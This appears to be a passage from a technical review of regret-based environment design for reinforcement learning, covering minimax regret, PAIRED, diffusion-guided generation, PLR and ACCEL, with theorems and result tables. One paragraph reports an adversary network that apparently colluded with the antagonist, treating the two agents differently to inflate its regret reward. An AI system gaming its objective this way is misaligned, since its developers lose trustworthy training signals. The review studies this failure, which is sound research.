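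This doesn't refute the theorem, because its premises exclude such mixtures. A mixture of successes and failures can have an expected return of 40, which belongs to neither class. The success guarantee therefore requires deterministic policies, but without mixed policies an equilibrium may not exist. The five-level table has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because once the adversary settles on a level, the agent gains by switching from π_A to a policy that earns 100 there. Ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't settle on π_A either, because it maximises expected return on the levels the adversary supplies, and for every distribution of levels some other policy does better.

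A weaker guarantee holds for mixtures if the levels are deterministic. If an agent fails on a solvable level with probability f, its expected regret there is at least f × C. Under Premise 3, there is a policy whose regret never exceeds the larger of the two spreads, and the best mixture's maximum regret can't be higher than that policy's. The best mixture therefore fails on any solvable level with probability at most the larger spread divided by the gap C.

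In the five-level table, this limit is one third, and the actual rate is one fifth. With the maze reward 1 − c × M/T and no discounting, the limit is c/(1 − c), or about 11% for c = 0.1. If all successes earn the same reward and all failures earn the same reward, the limit is zero and the full guarantee holds, even for mixed policies. A speed bonus therefore gives the adversary a reason to begin with easy levels, but it also weakens the guarantee.

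### Dependence on the available alternatives

Decision theorists found fault with minimax regret long before anyone trained agents with it. One old complaint concerns the effect mentioned earlier, that a newly available option can change the ranking of two others. This can happen even when the rule rejects the new option, as in an invented example with two levels:

| Policy | Return in open room | Return in maze | Largest regret without R | Largest regret with R |
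|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| R | 0 | 0.8 | – | 0.9 |

Without R, the rule selects P. Adding R raises the best return in the maze from 0.6 to 0.8, which doubles P's regret there, so the rule selects Q instead. If the agent can mix policies, adding R lowers the weight on P from 60% to 20%, even though R itself gets no weight.

This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that many decision theorists expect a rational rule to satisfy. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar example and notes that no fixed ranking of the options can represent such choices. Anderson and Zachary prove that the problem is widespread. Any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can be made the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable extra option.

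Adding an option can change which others minimax regret selects, even if the new option is not selected. This matters when firms propose the options. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to help decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. In an example from Anderson and Zachary with three possible projects, X, Y and Z, the rule selects X and Y if Z is unavailable, but only Y if Z is available.

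The fault is also hard to remove. Anderson and Zachary show that any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies independence amounts to minimising expected cost under some fixed probabilities. Such a rule would never pick π_A in the five-level table.

Some dispute that independence is worth having. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) argues that what matters is how well the chosen option performs. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some, and minimax regret never picks a dominated option when its choice is unique. Manski also notes that Herman Chernoff, who pressed the objection in 1954, gave no argument for the condition except his feeling that reasonable rules should meet it. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats violations of independence as a sign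 that the decision maker perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities.

The dependence is limited, because a new option can change the ranking of the others only if it is the unique best in some state, as R is in the maze. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that minimax regret is immune to decoys, which are inferior options that make a similar one look better by comparison. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) uses axioms from Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz to argue against both minimax regret and Laplace's rule.

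The objection matters little in practice for an agent in a maze. Beukman and colleagues calculate the best return in their maze experiments from the shortest path, which does not depend on the policies being considered. The objection matters more when the best return is unknown and a method compares the agent with another trained agent instead, because the adversary's payoff then depends on what that other agent happens to have learned.

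### Indifference to probability

Minimax regret also ignores how likely each level is. Suppose that one policy has a regret of 0.30 in a single maze and none in any other, while a second policy has a regret of 0.29 in every maze. Minimax regret ranks the second policy higher, even if the maze where the first does badly turns up once in a million episodes. This drawback comes with an advantage over Laplace's rule, because listing a level twice makes no difference under minimax regret, and so the number of times a level appears can't indicate its probability.

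Savage later lost confidence in the rule. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) lists minimax rules among "ill-founded frequentistic devices" and gives personal probabilities a central role in statistics. Anderson and Zachary add that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on an equally arbitrary list of scenarios. When a decision consists of n continuous quantities and the costs have a suitable convex shape, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. If a planner chooses a single number, such as a generating capacity, the answer may therefore depend on two extreme scenarios. The corresponding judgement in environment design is which levels to include in Θ.

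The usual defence of ignoring probabilities is that the decision maker has no credible ones to use. Manski points out that Bayesian statisticians have not agreed on a default distribution for such cases, and that the choice of distribution affects the decision. Ignoring probabilities also need not make decisions much worse. Anderson and Zachary simulated choices among three options whose costs in two equally likely scenarios were random numbers between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when minimising the largest cost, 0.329 under minimax regret, and 0.325 when minimising expected cost with known probabilities. But equal probabilities favour a rule that treats the scenarios alike.

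Some compromises use partial knowledge of the probabilities. Anderson and Zachary let a planner specify, for example, that an extreme scenario is no more likely than an ordinary one, and then take the worst case over the probabilities that remain possible. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives each candidate probability distribution a weight and minimises the largest weighted expected regret.

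Minimax regret also runs into difficulty when the agent learns something partway through an episode. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, an agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Before the signal arrives, the minimax regret plan is to follow it, which gives an expected return of 98 and a regret of 2 on either level. But if the agent applies minimax regret again after seeing the signal, both levels are still possible, so it would bet each way half the time and have a regret of 100.

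Training on whole episodes avoids the problem, because the adversary's payoff then depends on the complete policy. The problem returns if the developer also wants the agent to satisfy minimax regret at every later point. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) addresses the general problem by adding axioms that link choices across different possible data, and derives a version of minimax regret that stays consistent as data arrive.

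## PAIRED and its three-player equilibrium

An adversary that receives regret as its payoff needs to know the best return any policy could get on each level. A path-finding algorithm can work this out for a maze, but in most environments nobody knows it. Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced the unknown optimal policy with a second learning agent. They named the agent they wanted to train the protagonist and the second one the antagonist. Both play the same level, and the difference between their returns stands in for regret:

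Regret_θ(π^P, π^A) = U_θ(π^A) − U_θ(π^P)

Here π^P is the protagonist's policy and π^A is the antagonist's. PAIRED stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents score 0 and the adversary gets no reward. It is rewarded only for levels where the antagonist outscores the protagonist, which shows that a better return than the protagonist's is possible.

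### One round of training

The adversary is a neural network that builds a maze one object at a time. At each step it takes as input the whole current grid, the step number, and 50 random numbers that allow it to build a different maze each time. It then picks one of the 13 × 13 inner tiles for the next object. It places the start first, then the goal, and uses the next 50 steps for walls. Placing a wall on an occupied tile does nothing, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls.

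Each round of training has five steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist plays several episodes on it.
3. The antagonist plays several episodes on the same level.
4. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
5. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise the regret, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

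Suppose the antagonist's best episode reaches the goal at step 50, for a return of 0.82 without discounting. The protagonist plays four episodes, fails two and reaches the goal at step 100 in the other two, for an average return of 0.32. The adversary receives the difference, 0.50.

Dennis and colleagues found that comparing the antagonist's best return with the protagonist's average return made the adversary's reward less noisy. This comparison also makes the regret estimate positive when the two agents are equally good. If each agent plays four episodes of a level and solves it half the time for a reward of 1, the antagonist's best return is 1 with probability 0.94, while the protagonist averages 0.5, so the adversary receives about 0.44 on average.

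Accounts of PAIRED differ on how the two agents are rewarded. In the published algorithm, the antagonist's reward is the regret and the protagonist's is the negative of the regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes a version in which both agents maximise their ordinary return and only the adversary maximises regret. In principle the agents have the same incentives either way, because neither can affect the other's return on a given level.

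In Dennis and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on ordinary rewards learned to solve more complex mazes than agents trained on regret, perhaps because regret also varies with the other agent's luck. But the tests on unseen mazes used agents trained on regret. At every step, each of these agents lost reward equal to the other agent's best return divided by the maximum episode length. An agent that finished early avoided the remaining deductions, so the penalty also rewarded speed.

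### Two theorems about the equilibrium

Dennis and colleagues prove two results that apply if training reaches an equilibrium. The stronger one, Theorem 2, assumes that the three players are at a Nash equilibrium and that the antagonist and adversary are jointly a best response to the protagonist. This second condition means that they could not raise the regret even by changing the antagonist's policy and the level at the same time. Under these assumptions, the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy.

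The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as a single player, whose strategy consists of a policy and a level. This player's gain is the protagonist's loss, so the game is two-player and zero-sum, and the minimax theorem applies. Because the combined player can choose any policy for any level, the most it can win is the protagonist's largest true regret.

Theorem 10 drops the premise about joint best responses. It states that at any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could match the antagonist's return by copying its policy, so at equilibrium the antagonist can't have a higher return on the levels the adversary chooses. The antagonist can't have a higher return on any other level either, because the adversary would switch to that level.

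Doing as well as the antagonist means little if the antagonist is bad. For example, in a game with two levels, where success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0, both agents can solve level 1, neither can solve level 2, and the adversary always plays level 1. The table shows what happens when players change their strategies.

| Change | Level played | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret estimate |
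|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversary switches level | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antagonist learns level 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Protagonist learns level 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Antagonist learns level 2 and adversary switches | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No player can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It satisfies Theorem 10, since the agents perform equally well on both levels. But the protagonist fails level 2, where its true regret is 1, the highest possible. The last row shows that the antagonist and the adversary could gain by changing their strategies together, so the premise of Theorem 2 fails. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) states more generally that without this coordination, PAIRED minimises regret only with respect to the antagonist's policy.

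Something very similar happened in the experiments of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, where some mazes required the agent to use a key. The antagonist trained on the same mazes as the protagonist, so it was just as unlikely to learn to use keys. The adversary therefore had little to gain from building mazes that required one, and the protagonist did extremely poorly on hand-designed test mazes that did.

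Together, the two theorems also imply that when the three players choose independently, the premises of Theorem 2 can hold only if a single policy is optimal on every level. Dennis and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. It follows because the difference in returns can't be positive at a Nash equilibrium, so if the antagonist and adversary are also a joint best response, no policy beats the protagonist on any level.

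The hidden-goal game has no such policy. Its minimax regret solution has the protagonist go left half the time, with a regret of 0.5. The adversary and antagonist can guarantee that much regret only if the antagonist knows which arm the adversary chose, for instance because both see the same coin toss. The proof allows this by treating them as one player, but in PAIRED the antagonist sees no more of the level than the protagonist does. Without shared information, the game has an equilibrium in which both agents always go left and the adversary hides the goal at random. The average difference in returns is then 0, although the protagonist always fails when the goal is on the right.

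Using the antagonist's best episode can partly make up for this. An antagonist that goes left half the time will probably find the goal at least once in several attempts, so its best return is close to an informed policy's. This works only if the antagonist varies its behaviour enough to find the goal by chance.

### When coordination becomes collusion

The antagonist and adversary can also cooperate in a way that ruins the comparison. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes an early attempt to use PAIRED for robot control, in which the adversary changed the forces on the robot's joints during the episode. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart. It pushed the protagonist noticeably harder and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap in returns without producing a useful level for the protagonist.

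The researchers did not fully establish how the adversary recognised the agents. The two agents may have begun to visit different states, so that the robot's current position revealed which agent was acting. Dharna and colleagues add that the antagonist might learn to return to states that the adversary could recognise.

Regret is meaningful only if both agents face the same level. In a maze they always do, because the adversary finishes building it before either agent starts. In the published hopper experiment, both agents received the same torques, and the adversary saw only the time step, so it could not favour one of them.

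### The maze experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a return-minimising adversary and with domain randomisation, using five random seeds for each method. PAIRED's mazes began with short paths and few walls and became more complex as the agents improved. Its protagonists learned to solve mazes with longer paths than agents trained with the other methods could. The return-minimising adversary produced agents about as capable as those trained on random mazes.

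The agents then attempted six unseen environments, with ten trials per seed. All the methods did well in the two that only changed the number of walls, though agents trained against the return-minimising adversary did significantly worse with 50 walls. The largest differences came in environments with long, winding routes. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a hand-designed maze in 18%. Agents trained against the return-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials respectively, and agents trained with domain randomisation never solved the labyrinth.

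These figures are less precise than they look, because each rests on 50 trials from only five trained agents, so 18% is nine successes. Dennis and colleagues also chose the training settings for this test using validation levels that included a different labyrinth and a different maze, so the test levels were less novel than "unseen" suggests. This doesn't obviously favour PAIRED, since all methods had a similar search over settings.

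Later comparisons did not reproduce PAIRED's advantage over domain randomisation. In *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained agents with both methods for 250 million steps and tested them on 12 mazes. Agents from each method solved the labyrinth 74% of the time. Over all 12 mazes, domain randomisation averaged 64% and PAIRED 59%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Their agents saw a seven-by-seven patch instead of five-by-five, and their random mazes had from 0 to 60 walls. Either change may have helped domain randomisation, but the 0% from 2020 clearly understates what it can do.

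Dennis and colleagues also tried to improve PAIRED by strengthening the antagonist, which Theorem 10 suggests should help. A fixed antagonist might stop learning, leaving the adversary with no incentive to build harder levels. In the first variant, a population of agents played each level, and the regret was the best agent's return minus the population's average. The second, Flexible PAIRED, used two agents and treated whichever did better as the antagonist.

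Both variants solved simpler mazes than the original and did worse on the test levels, though still better than domain randomisation or a return-minimising adversary. Dennis and colleagues suggest that performance fell because the adversary can't coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing. The results fit this explanation, but the variants changed other things too. With two agents, the best return minus the average is half the gap between them, whichever agent is ahead, so the adversary is no longer rewarded specifically for finding one protagonist's weaknesses.

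Later researchers kept using the flexible version. Chung and colleagues say it is known to improve learned generators, citing work on CLUTR, a method in which the adversary chooses from a learned, compressed description of levels. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also compares the best member of a population with its average, and adds a separate incentive for the generator to match the difficulty to the agents' current skill.

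### Problems in training the adversary

PAIRED's adversary has a hard reinforcement learning problem. It places 52 objects before it receives a single number as its reward, and that number doesn't indicate which placements produced it. The agents also keep changing, so a maze that produced a high reward earlier may produce none now. Building mazes tile by tile, as described earlier, made the problem harder, probably because most of the early mazes were impossible. Dennis and colleagues advise choosing an action space in which even an untrained adversary produces solvable levels.

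*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* examined two further failures. In mazes, the adversary's choices lost their randomness before training ended, a problem known as entropy collapse. The adversary settled on a narrow range of sparse mazes, and agents trained on these did poorly on the more complex test mazes.

The second failure occurred in a car-racing game, where the adversary defined a closed track by setting 12 points. Early in training, the adversary found tracks on which the protagonist did badly, and the protagonist never caught up. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler. The antagonist still did well on them and the protagonist did not, so the adversary had no reason to build harder ones. After 5 million steps, the protagonist couldn't drive round a simple circular track that the antagonist handled easily, even though both had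 used the same learning algorithm on the same tracks.

As the theory predicts, the adversary in this case offered easy levels that the protagonist failed. The curriculum argument for regret assumes that the agent will eventually master such levels, but the protagonist did not. The fact that some policy can solve a level does not guarantee that this protagonist can learn from it.

The paper tested two main repairs. One gives the adversary and both agents an entropy bonus, which rewards them for keeping their choices varied. The other trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist by giving similar probabilities to each action. The two agents can also be trained to imitate each other. The table gives the average solve rate on 12 test mazes and the average score on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

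| Training | Mazes, trained with 25 walls | Mazes, trained with 0 to 60 walls | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
| Protagonist imitates antagonist | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| Each imitates the other | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| Entropy bonus, protagonist imitates | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| Entropy bonus, each imitates | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Level-buffer method | 0.64 | 0.61 | 531 |

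The last row shows the strongest competing method in each setting, which is Robust PLR for the first and third columns and ACCEL for the second. Both methods store promising levels in a buffer and train on them again.

The entropy bonus helped in every setting. Imitation was less reliable, and on its own it made the agents worse in three of the four maze results. With both repairs, one-way imitation worked best for mazes with 25 walls, and two-way imitation worked best for car racing. A developer with a new environment would have to find the right combination by trial and error. The paper's search for settings used three of the 12 test mazes and three of the 20 test tracks, so the repaired versions may look a little better here than they would on new levels.

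Part of the improvement also comes from a weak baseline. PAIRED was run without an entropy bonus, whereas Dennis and colleagues had used one of 0.1 for the adversary in their tests on unseen mazes. On the same 12 mazes and after the same 250 million steps, PAIRED averaged 0.21 in these experiments and 0.59 in Chung and colleagues' experiments. PAIRED is hard to rank against other methods when its score can nearly triple from one implementation to another.

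Another experiment replaced the learned adversary with random edits to existing levels but kept the antagonist to measure regret. In mazes, this method did worse than a learned adversary with an entropy bonus. With a two-legged walker, it did better than ordinary PAIRED but worse than ACCEL, so the learned adversary was only one source of PAIRED's difficulties with the walker.

### Generating levels with diffusion models

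Chung and colleagues' method, ADD, generates environments with a diffusion model instead of a generator trained by reinforcement learning. A diffusion model is a type of neural network, used in many image generators, that learns to turn random noise into a realistic sample by removing a little of the noise at a time. ADD represents each maze as a 13 × 13 image with separate channels for the walls, the start and the goal. Before the agent begins training, the diffusion model learns to produce random mazes from 10 million examples.

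During training, ADD steers this model towards mazes where the agent's regret is high. A second network, the environment critic, takes a maze as input and predicts how likely the agent is to get each possible return. ADD estimates regret as the average of the best 15% of these predicted returns minus the average of all of them. Because the critic is a neural network, ADD can calculate how changing each tile would change this estimate. At every denoising step, it uses this calculation to adjust the maze so that the estimated regret rises. The generator therefore gets guidance on every tile at once, whereas PAIRED's adversary gets a single reward at the end.

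ADD also changes the game. Its generator maximises

E[ Regret_θ(π) ] + H(Λ)/ω, with θ drawn from Λ

where H(Λ) is the entropy of the distribution over levels and ω sets how much regret counts relative to variety. The best distribution has a simple form:

Λ(θ) ∝ u(θ) exp( ω × Regret_θ(π) )

with u the uniform distribution over levels. At ω = 0 this is domain randomisation, and as ω grows it concentrates on the levels with the most regret. Chung and colleagues used ω = 5 for mazes, which makes a level with a regret of 0.5 about 12 times as likely as one with none. They prove that, for finite problems, the value of this game is the same whichever side moves first, as in the minimax theorem.

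The agent at the solution has a "soft" minimax regret policy, which can differ a lot from a true one. Regret in the maze is at most 1, so with ω = 5 no level can become more than about 148 times as likely as another. A true regret-maximising adversary would keep generating the layout where the agent does worst. ADD would almost never generate that layout, because there are more than 10^47 possible layouts. The agent therefore gets more varied training but less protection against the worst case.

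ADD solved 85% of trials on the 12 test mazes, compared with 72% for ACCEL. Without guidance, the same diffusion model produced agents that solved 63%, about the same as domain randomisation, so the improvement came from guiding the model towards regret. ACCEL uses extra episodes to evaluate levels. When ADD ran for half as many steps, to match the number of policy updates, the two tied at 72%. At full length, ADD still needed less computing time, about 56 hours per run compared with roughly 100 for ACCEL.

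ADD's mazes also remained varied, covering a much larger area of the space of mazes than those of PAIRED's adversary, which ended up in only one region. On the two-legged walker, most random terrain was too hard for an untrained agent, and every other method produced training returns of about zero or below. ADD generated easier terrain and had the highest return on all six test courses, but its average was about 150, and a walker that reaches the end of a course earns over 300.

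ADD has no antagonist, so it compares the agent's average return with the average over its own best episodes. If the critic predicts that the agent will always fail a level, both averages are 0 and so is the estimated regret, even if another policy could easily solve the level. Chung and colleagues acknowledge having no tight bound on the error in their estimate and no proof that training reaches the solution. The critic also lags slightly behind the agent, because it learns from episodes played before the agent's latest update.

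Strong guidance can also produce invalid environments. *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models* (2025), which uses guided diffusion to design environments for several agents, reports this problem when ω is raised. The guidance moves samples so far from the training data that the diffusion model can no longer turn them into sensible layouts. This limits how closely such a generator can approximate a true regret-maximising adversary.

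### A teacher that sees the agent's scores

PAIRED's adversary can infer the protagonist's abilities only from its own rewards. Li and Varakantham (2023) argue in *Enhancing the Hierarchical Environment Design via Generative Trajectory Modeling* that this makes the adversary slow to adapt when the protagonist changes. The latest version of their method, SHED, appears in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026). SHED's teacher uses the agent's scores on a fixed set of 10 or 15 evaluation levels to choose the next training level.

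In SHED, the teacher's reward is the agent's total improvement on the evaluation levels, minus a penalty for uneven progress. With three evaluation levels, an agent that improves by 0.1 on each makes the same total progress as one that improves by 0.3 on a single level. The penalty is zero for the first agent and 1.73η for the second, where η is a weight that the developer sets. Because the reward does not include regret, neither of PAIRED's theorems applies to SHED, and an equilibrium between teacher and agent would not imply any guarantee about worst-case regret.

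Training such a teacher is slow because it gets each example only after the agent has finished training on a level. Li and colleagues therefore use a diffusion model here too, to generate examples of how an agent's scores would change after training on a given level. The teacher learns from a mixture of these and real examples. It teaches 50 agents in turn, each starting from scratch and training on 50 levels, for about 2,500 levels in total. After that, it can train a new agent with only 50 levels.

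Under this budget, SHED's agents outperformed those from PAIRED, ACCEL and domain randomisation in a moon-landing game, on the two-legged walker and in mazes. PAIRED's results varied widely between its five runs. However, the budget suits SHED, because each agent had only 1,000 policy updates, compared with 30,000 in ACCEL's original experiments. The comparison is useful to a developer who has to train many agents with little compute, but much less useful to one who wants the best single agent.

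SHED also avoids the problem that makes PAIRED's adversary so hard to train. Its teacher chooses a few general features of a maze, such as its size and structure, and ChatGPT produces a matching layout, so the teacher never has to place individual walls. In the walker environment, the teacher sets eight parameters. Li and colleagues expect SHED to become less efficient when the teacher has many parameters to control, and suggest that approaches based on random levels may scale better in those cases.

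## Selecting levels instead of generating them

An adversary can select levels instead of learning to build them. It draws many at random, lets the agent try each one, and keeps those where the agent's regret seems highest. This search avoids PAIRED's problem of working out which of 52 placements made a maze hard. It can also switch to a different stored level as soon as the agent improves, whereas a learned adversary needs many updates to change what it builds.

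### Prioritised level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the standard version of this search, known as PLR. It needs no control over how levels are made, only an identifier, such as a random seed, that recreates the same level later. When the supply of levels is unlimited, PLR keeps the most promising ones in a level buffer of fixed size. Before each episode, it chooses at random between two steps:

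1. It draws a new level, the agent plays it, and PLR scores the result. The level enters the buffer if there is room, or if its score beats that of the stored level with the lowest chance of replay.
2. It draws a stored level, the agent plays it again, and the new score replaces the old one.

The chance of replaying a stored level θᵢ depends on its score and on its staleness, the number of episodes since the agent last played it:

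P(θᵢ) = (1 − ρ) × wᵢ / Σ w + ρ × aᵢ / Σ a

where wᵢ = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β), with rank 1 for the highest score, and aᵢ is the staleness. The parameter β controls how strongly PLR favours the top ranks, and ρ is the weight on staleness. With β and ρ both at 0.3, the highest-ranked level takes up about 61% of replays and the next about 6%. The top level therefore dominates training until the agent improves on it and its score falls. The staleness term is there because a score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level. A maze that was impossible for the agent 10,000 episodes ago may now be just right.

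The original score was the average absolute error in the agent's predictions of its own return, not an estimate of regret. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that an agent can easily predict its return on levels it always fails, so those levels score low. Levels at the edge of its ability give varying results, which it predicts badly.

PLR was tested on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. Test returns were on average 28% higher with PLR than with uniform sampling of the training levels, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. The gains appeared only when PLR used both scores and staleness. In a set of mazes with obstructed doors, PLR gradually moved towards harder levels without any information about their difficulty. An agent trained with PLR on 6,000 mazes did better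 on new ones than an agent that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion available.

### A game with two teachers

PLR began as a heuristic, with no guarantee about the final policy. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* provided a guarantee by modelling PLR as a dual curriculum game, played between an agent and two teachers. Teacher 1 provides the level with probability p, and teacher 2 provides it otherwise. In PLR, teacher 1 replays levels with high regret. Teacher 2 draws random levels and has a constant payoff, as in domain randomisation.

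The main theorem compares this game with an ordinary one in which a single teacher has the combined payoff p U₁ + (1 − p) U₂. U₁ and U₂ are the two teachers' payoffs, and B is the largest possible difference between them on the same level with the same policy.

At an equilibrium of the three-player game, each teacher plays its own best level, θ₁ or θ₂, because neither can affect the other's payoff. Suppose the single teacher copies them, playing θ₁ with probability p and θ₂ otherwise. Its expected payoff is

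p² U₁(θ₁) + p(1 − p) [ U₂(θ₁) + U₁(θ₂) ] + (1 − p)² U₂(θ₂)

The terms in square brackets score each level by the other teacher's payoff. By the definition of B, U₂(θ₁) is at least U₁(θ₁) − B, and U₁(θ₂) is at least U₂(θ₂) − B. Substituting these gives a payoff of at least

p U₁(θ₁) + (1 − p) U₂(θ₂) − 2Bp(1 − p)

The single teacher's utility cannot exceed p U₁(θ₁) + (1 − p) U₂(θ₂), because θ₁ maximises U₁ and θ₂ maximises U₂. Copying therefore lowers its utility by at most 2Bp(1 − p) compared with its best strategy. The agent faces the same mixture of levels in both games, so its policy is still a best response. Together, these strategies form a 2Bp(1 − p)-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than this amount by changing only its own strategy.

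With B = 1, the bound is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.18 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. At p = 0.1, though, the combined payoff comes mostly from the random teacher and depends little on regret. A developer who cares about worst-case regret needs the bound for teacher 1's payoff alone, which is 2B(1 − p). This is 0.2 at p = 0.9 but 1 at p = 0.5, which guarantees nothing if regret can never exceed 1.

Training on random levels can do real damage, as an example from the paper's proof shows. With p = 0.5, its payoffs can take these values:

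| Policy | Rare level 1 | Rare level 2 | Each of several hundred ordinary levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All-rounder 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| All-rounder 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The minimax regret policy chooses each of the two specialists with probability 0.5, for a regret of 0.5 on each rare level. But if half of the training levels are random, a specialist earns only about 0.25 on average, while an all-rounder earns 0.26. So the agent learns to mix the all-rounders, and its regret on each rare level rises to 0.74.

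### Learning only from replayed levels

The bound of 2B(1 − p) is zero when p is 1, meaning that the agent learns only from the teacher that maximises regret. Robust PLR applies this by updating the agent's policy only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them. If half of all episodes are replays, the agent discards half of its experience, which in theory gives it a better guarantee.

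The paper tested robust PLR in mazes and in car racing, with 10 runs of each method. In the maze experiments, agents trained for 250 million steps on mazes of up to 25 walls and then tried eight unseen mazes. In car racing, agents trained on random tracks and then drove on the 20 Formula 1 tracks. The table gives the average test scores.

| Method | Mazes | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Return-minimising adversary | 0.0 | – |
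| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED (PAIRED with replay) | 0.4 | 293 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

The car-racing result is stronger evidence for discarding data than the maze result. In car racing, robust PLR beat PLR by a wide margin with the same number of steps and half as many policy updates. In the mazes, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 is about the size of the standard errors. It became statistically significant only when robust PLR trained for twice as many steps, to match PLR's number of updates, and reached 0.7. The hyperparameter search also used three of the eight test mazes.

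The replay methods' advantage over domain randomisation depends on how the random levels are generated. With up to 50 walls allowed instead of 25, domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved most of the test mazes almost perfectly after 500 million steps, while PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation. Dennis and colleagues had given their domain randomisation baseline only 25 walls, against 50 for PAIRED, which helps explain why later comparisons did not reproduce PAIRED's lead.

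The theorem explains only part of robust PLR's success. In car racing, the best settings had a staleness weight of 0.7, so 70% of replays depended only on how long ago the agent had last driven the track. In the theorem's terms, these replays come from a teacher that ignores regret, so p is at most 0.3 and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. But the buffer held only the 8,000 most promising tracks, so even these replays were harder than random ones. Filtering levels may matter more in practice than finding the single worst one.

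REPAIRED combines replay with a learned adversary by replacing the random sampler with PAIRED's adversary. The protagonist and antagonist each have their own buffer and learn only from replayed levels, while the adversary learns from new ones. Both teachers now maximise regret, so B = 0 and the equilibrium is exact for any p. This result assumes that the teachers use the true regret, but the estimated regret can be too low if the antagonist is weak.

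Replay greatly improved PAIRED in both environments, but the combination, REPAIRED, still scored below robust PLR, which uses a random sampler, so the learned adversary did not help as a source of levels. The paper suggests that regret in these environments may depend on only a few features of a level, which would make hard levels easy to find by random search.

### Editing hard levels

Random search becomes less effective as the agent improves, because a smaller share of random levels still challenges it. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with ACCEL, which builds on the hard levels it has already found. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing a wall, or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL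 stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so editing a hard level is a good way to find more.

ACCEL usually starts from the simplest levels, such as empty rooms, and its edits accumulate over many generations. In one series of edited mazes, agents from four stages of training could all solve the maze at generation 27. By generation 63, only the agents from the two latest stages earned a high return.

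The next table compares ACCEL with robust PLR and domain randomisation. The maze column gives the average solve rate on 12 test mazes over five runs, and the walker column gives the average return on six obstacle courses over 10 runs.

| Method | Mazes | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.62 | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 0.71 | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 0.88 | 141 |
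| ACCEL, starting from simple levels | 0.90 | 203 |

The starting point hardly mattered in the mazes, but on the walker it accounted for more than half of ACCEL's gain over robust PLR. Some of that gain came from the designers knowing which terrain is easy. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that such a starting point may not always exist. In hide-and-seek, for example, a level that is easy for the agent may need a more complex design.

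Another experiment separated the effect of editing from that of examining more levels. It replaced each edited level with an extra random one, and the solve rate on the test mazes fell from 0.79 to 0.58. An editor trained to maximise estimated regret scored 0.74, no better than random edits.

ACCEL agents also did better in mazes much larger than those they had trained on. In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, they succeeded in 53% of trials, compared with 25% for robust PLR. At 101 by 101 tiles, the rates were 8% and 4%.

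In the walker environment, ACCEL produced courses about as hard as POET's while using less than 1% of POET's training steps. But its single agent solved only 12% of a varied set of extremely hard courses, compared with 1% for robust PLR, and rarely solved the six POET courses that Parker-Holder and colleagues recreated. POET trains specialists, which is an easier problem than training one agent for every course.

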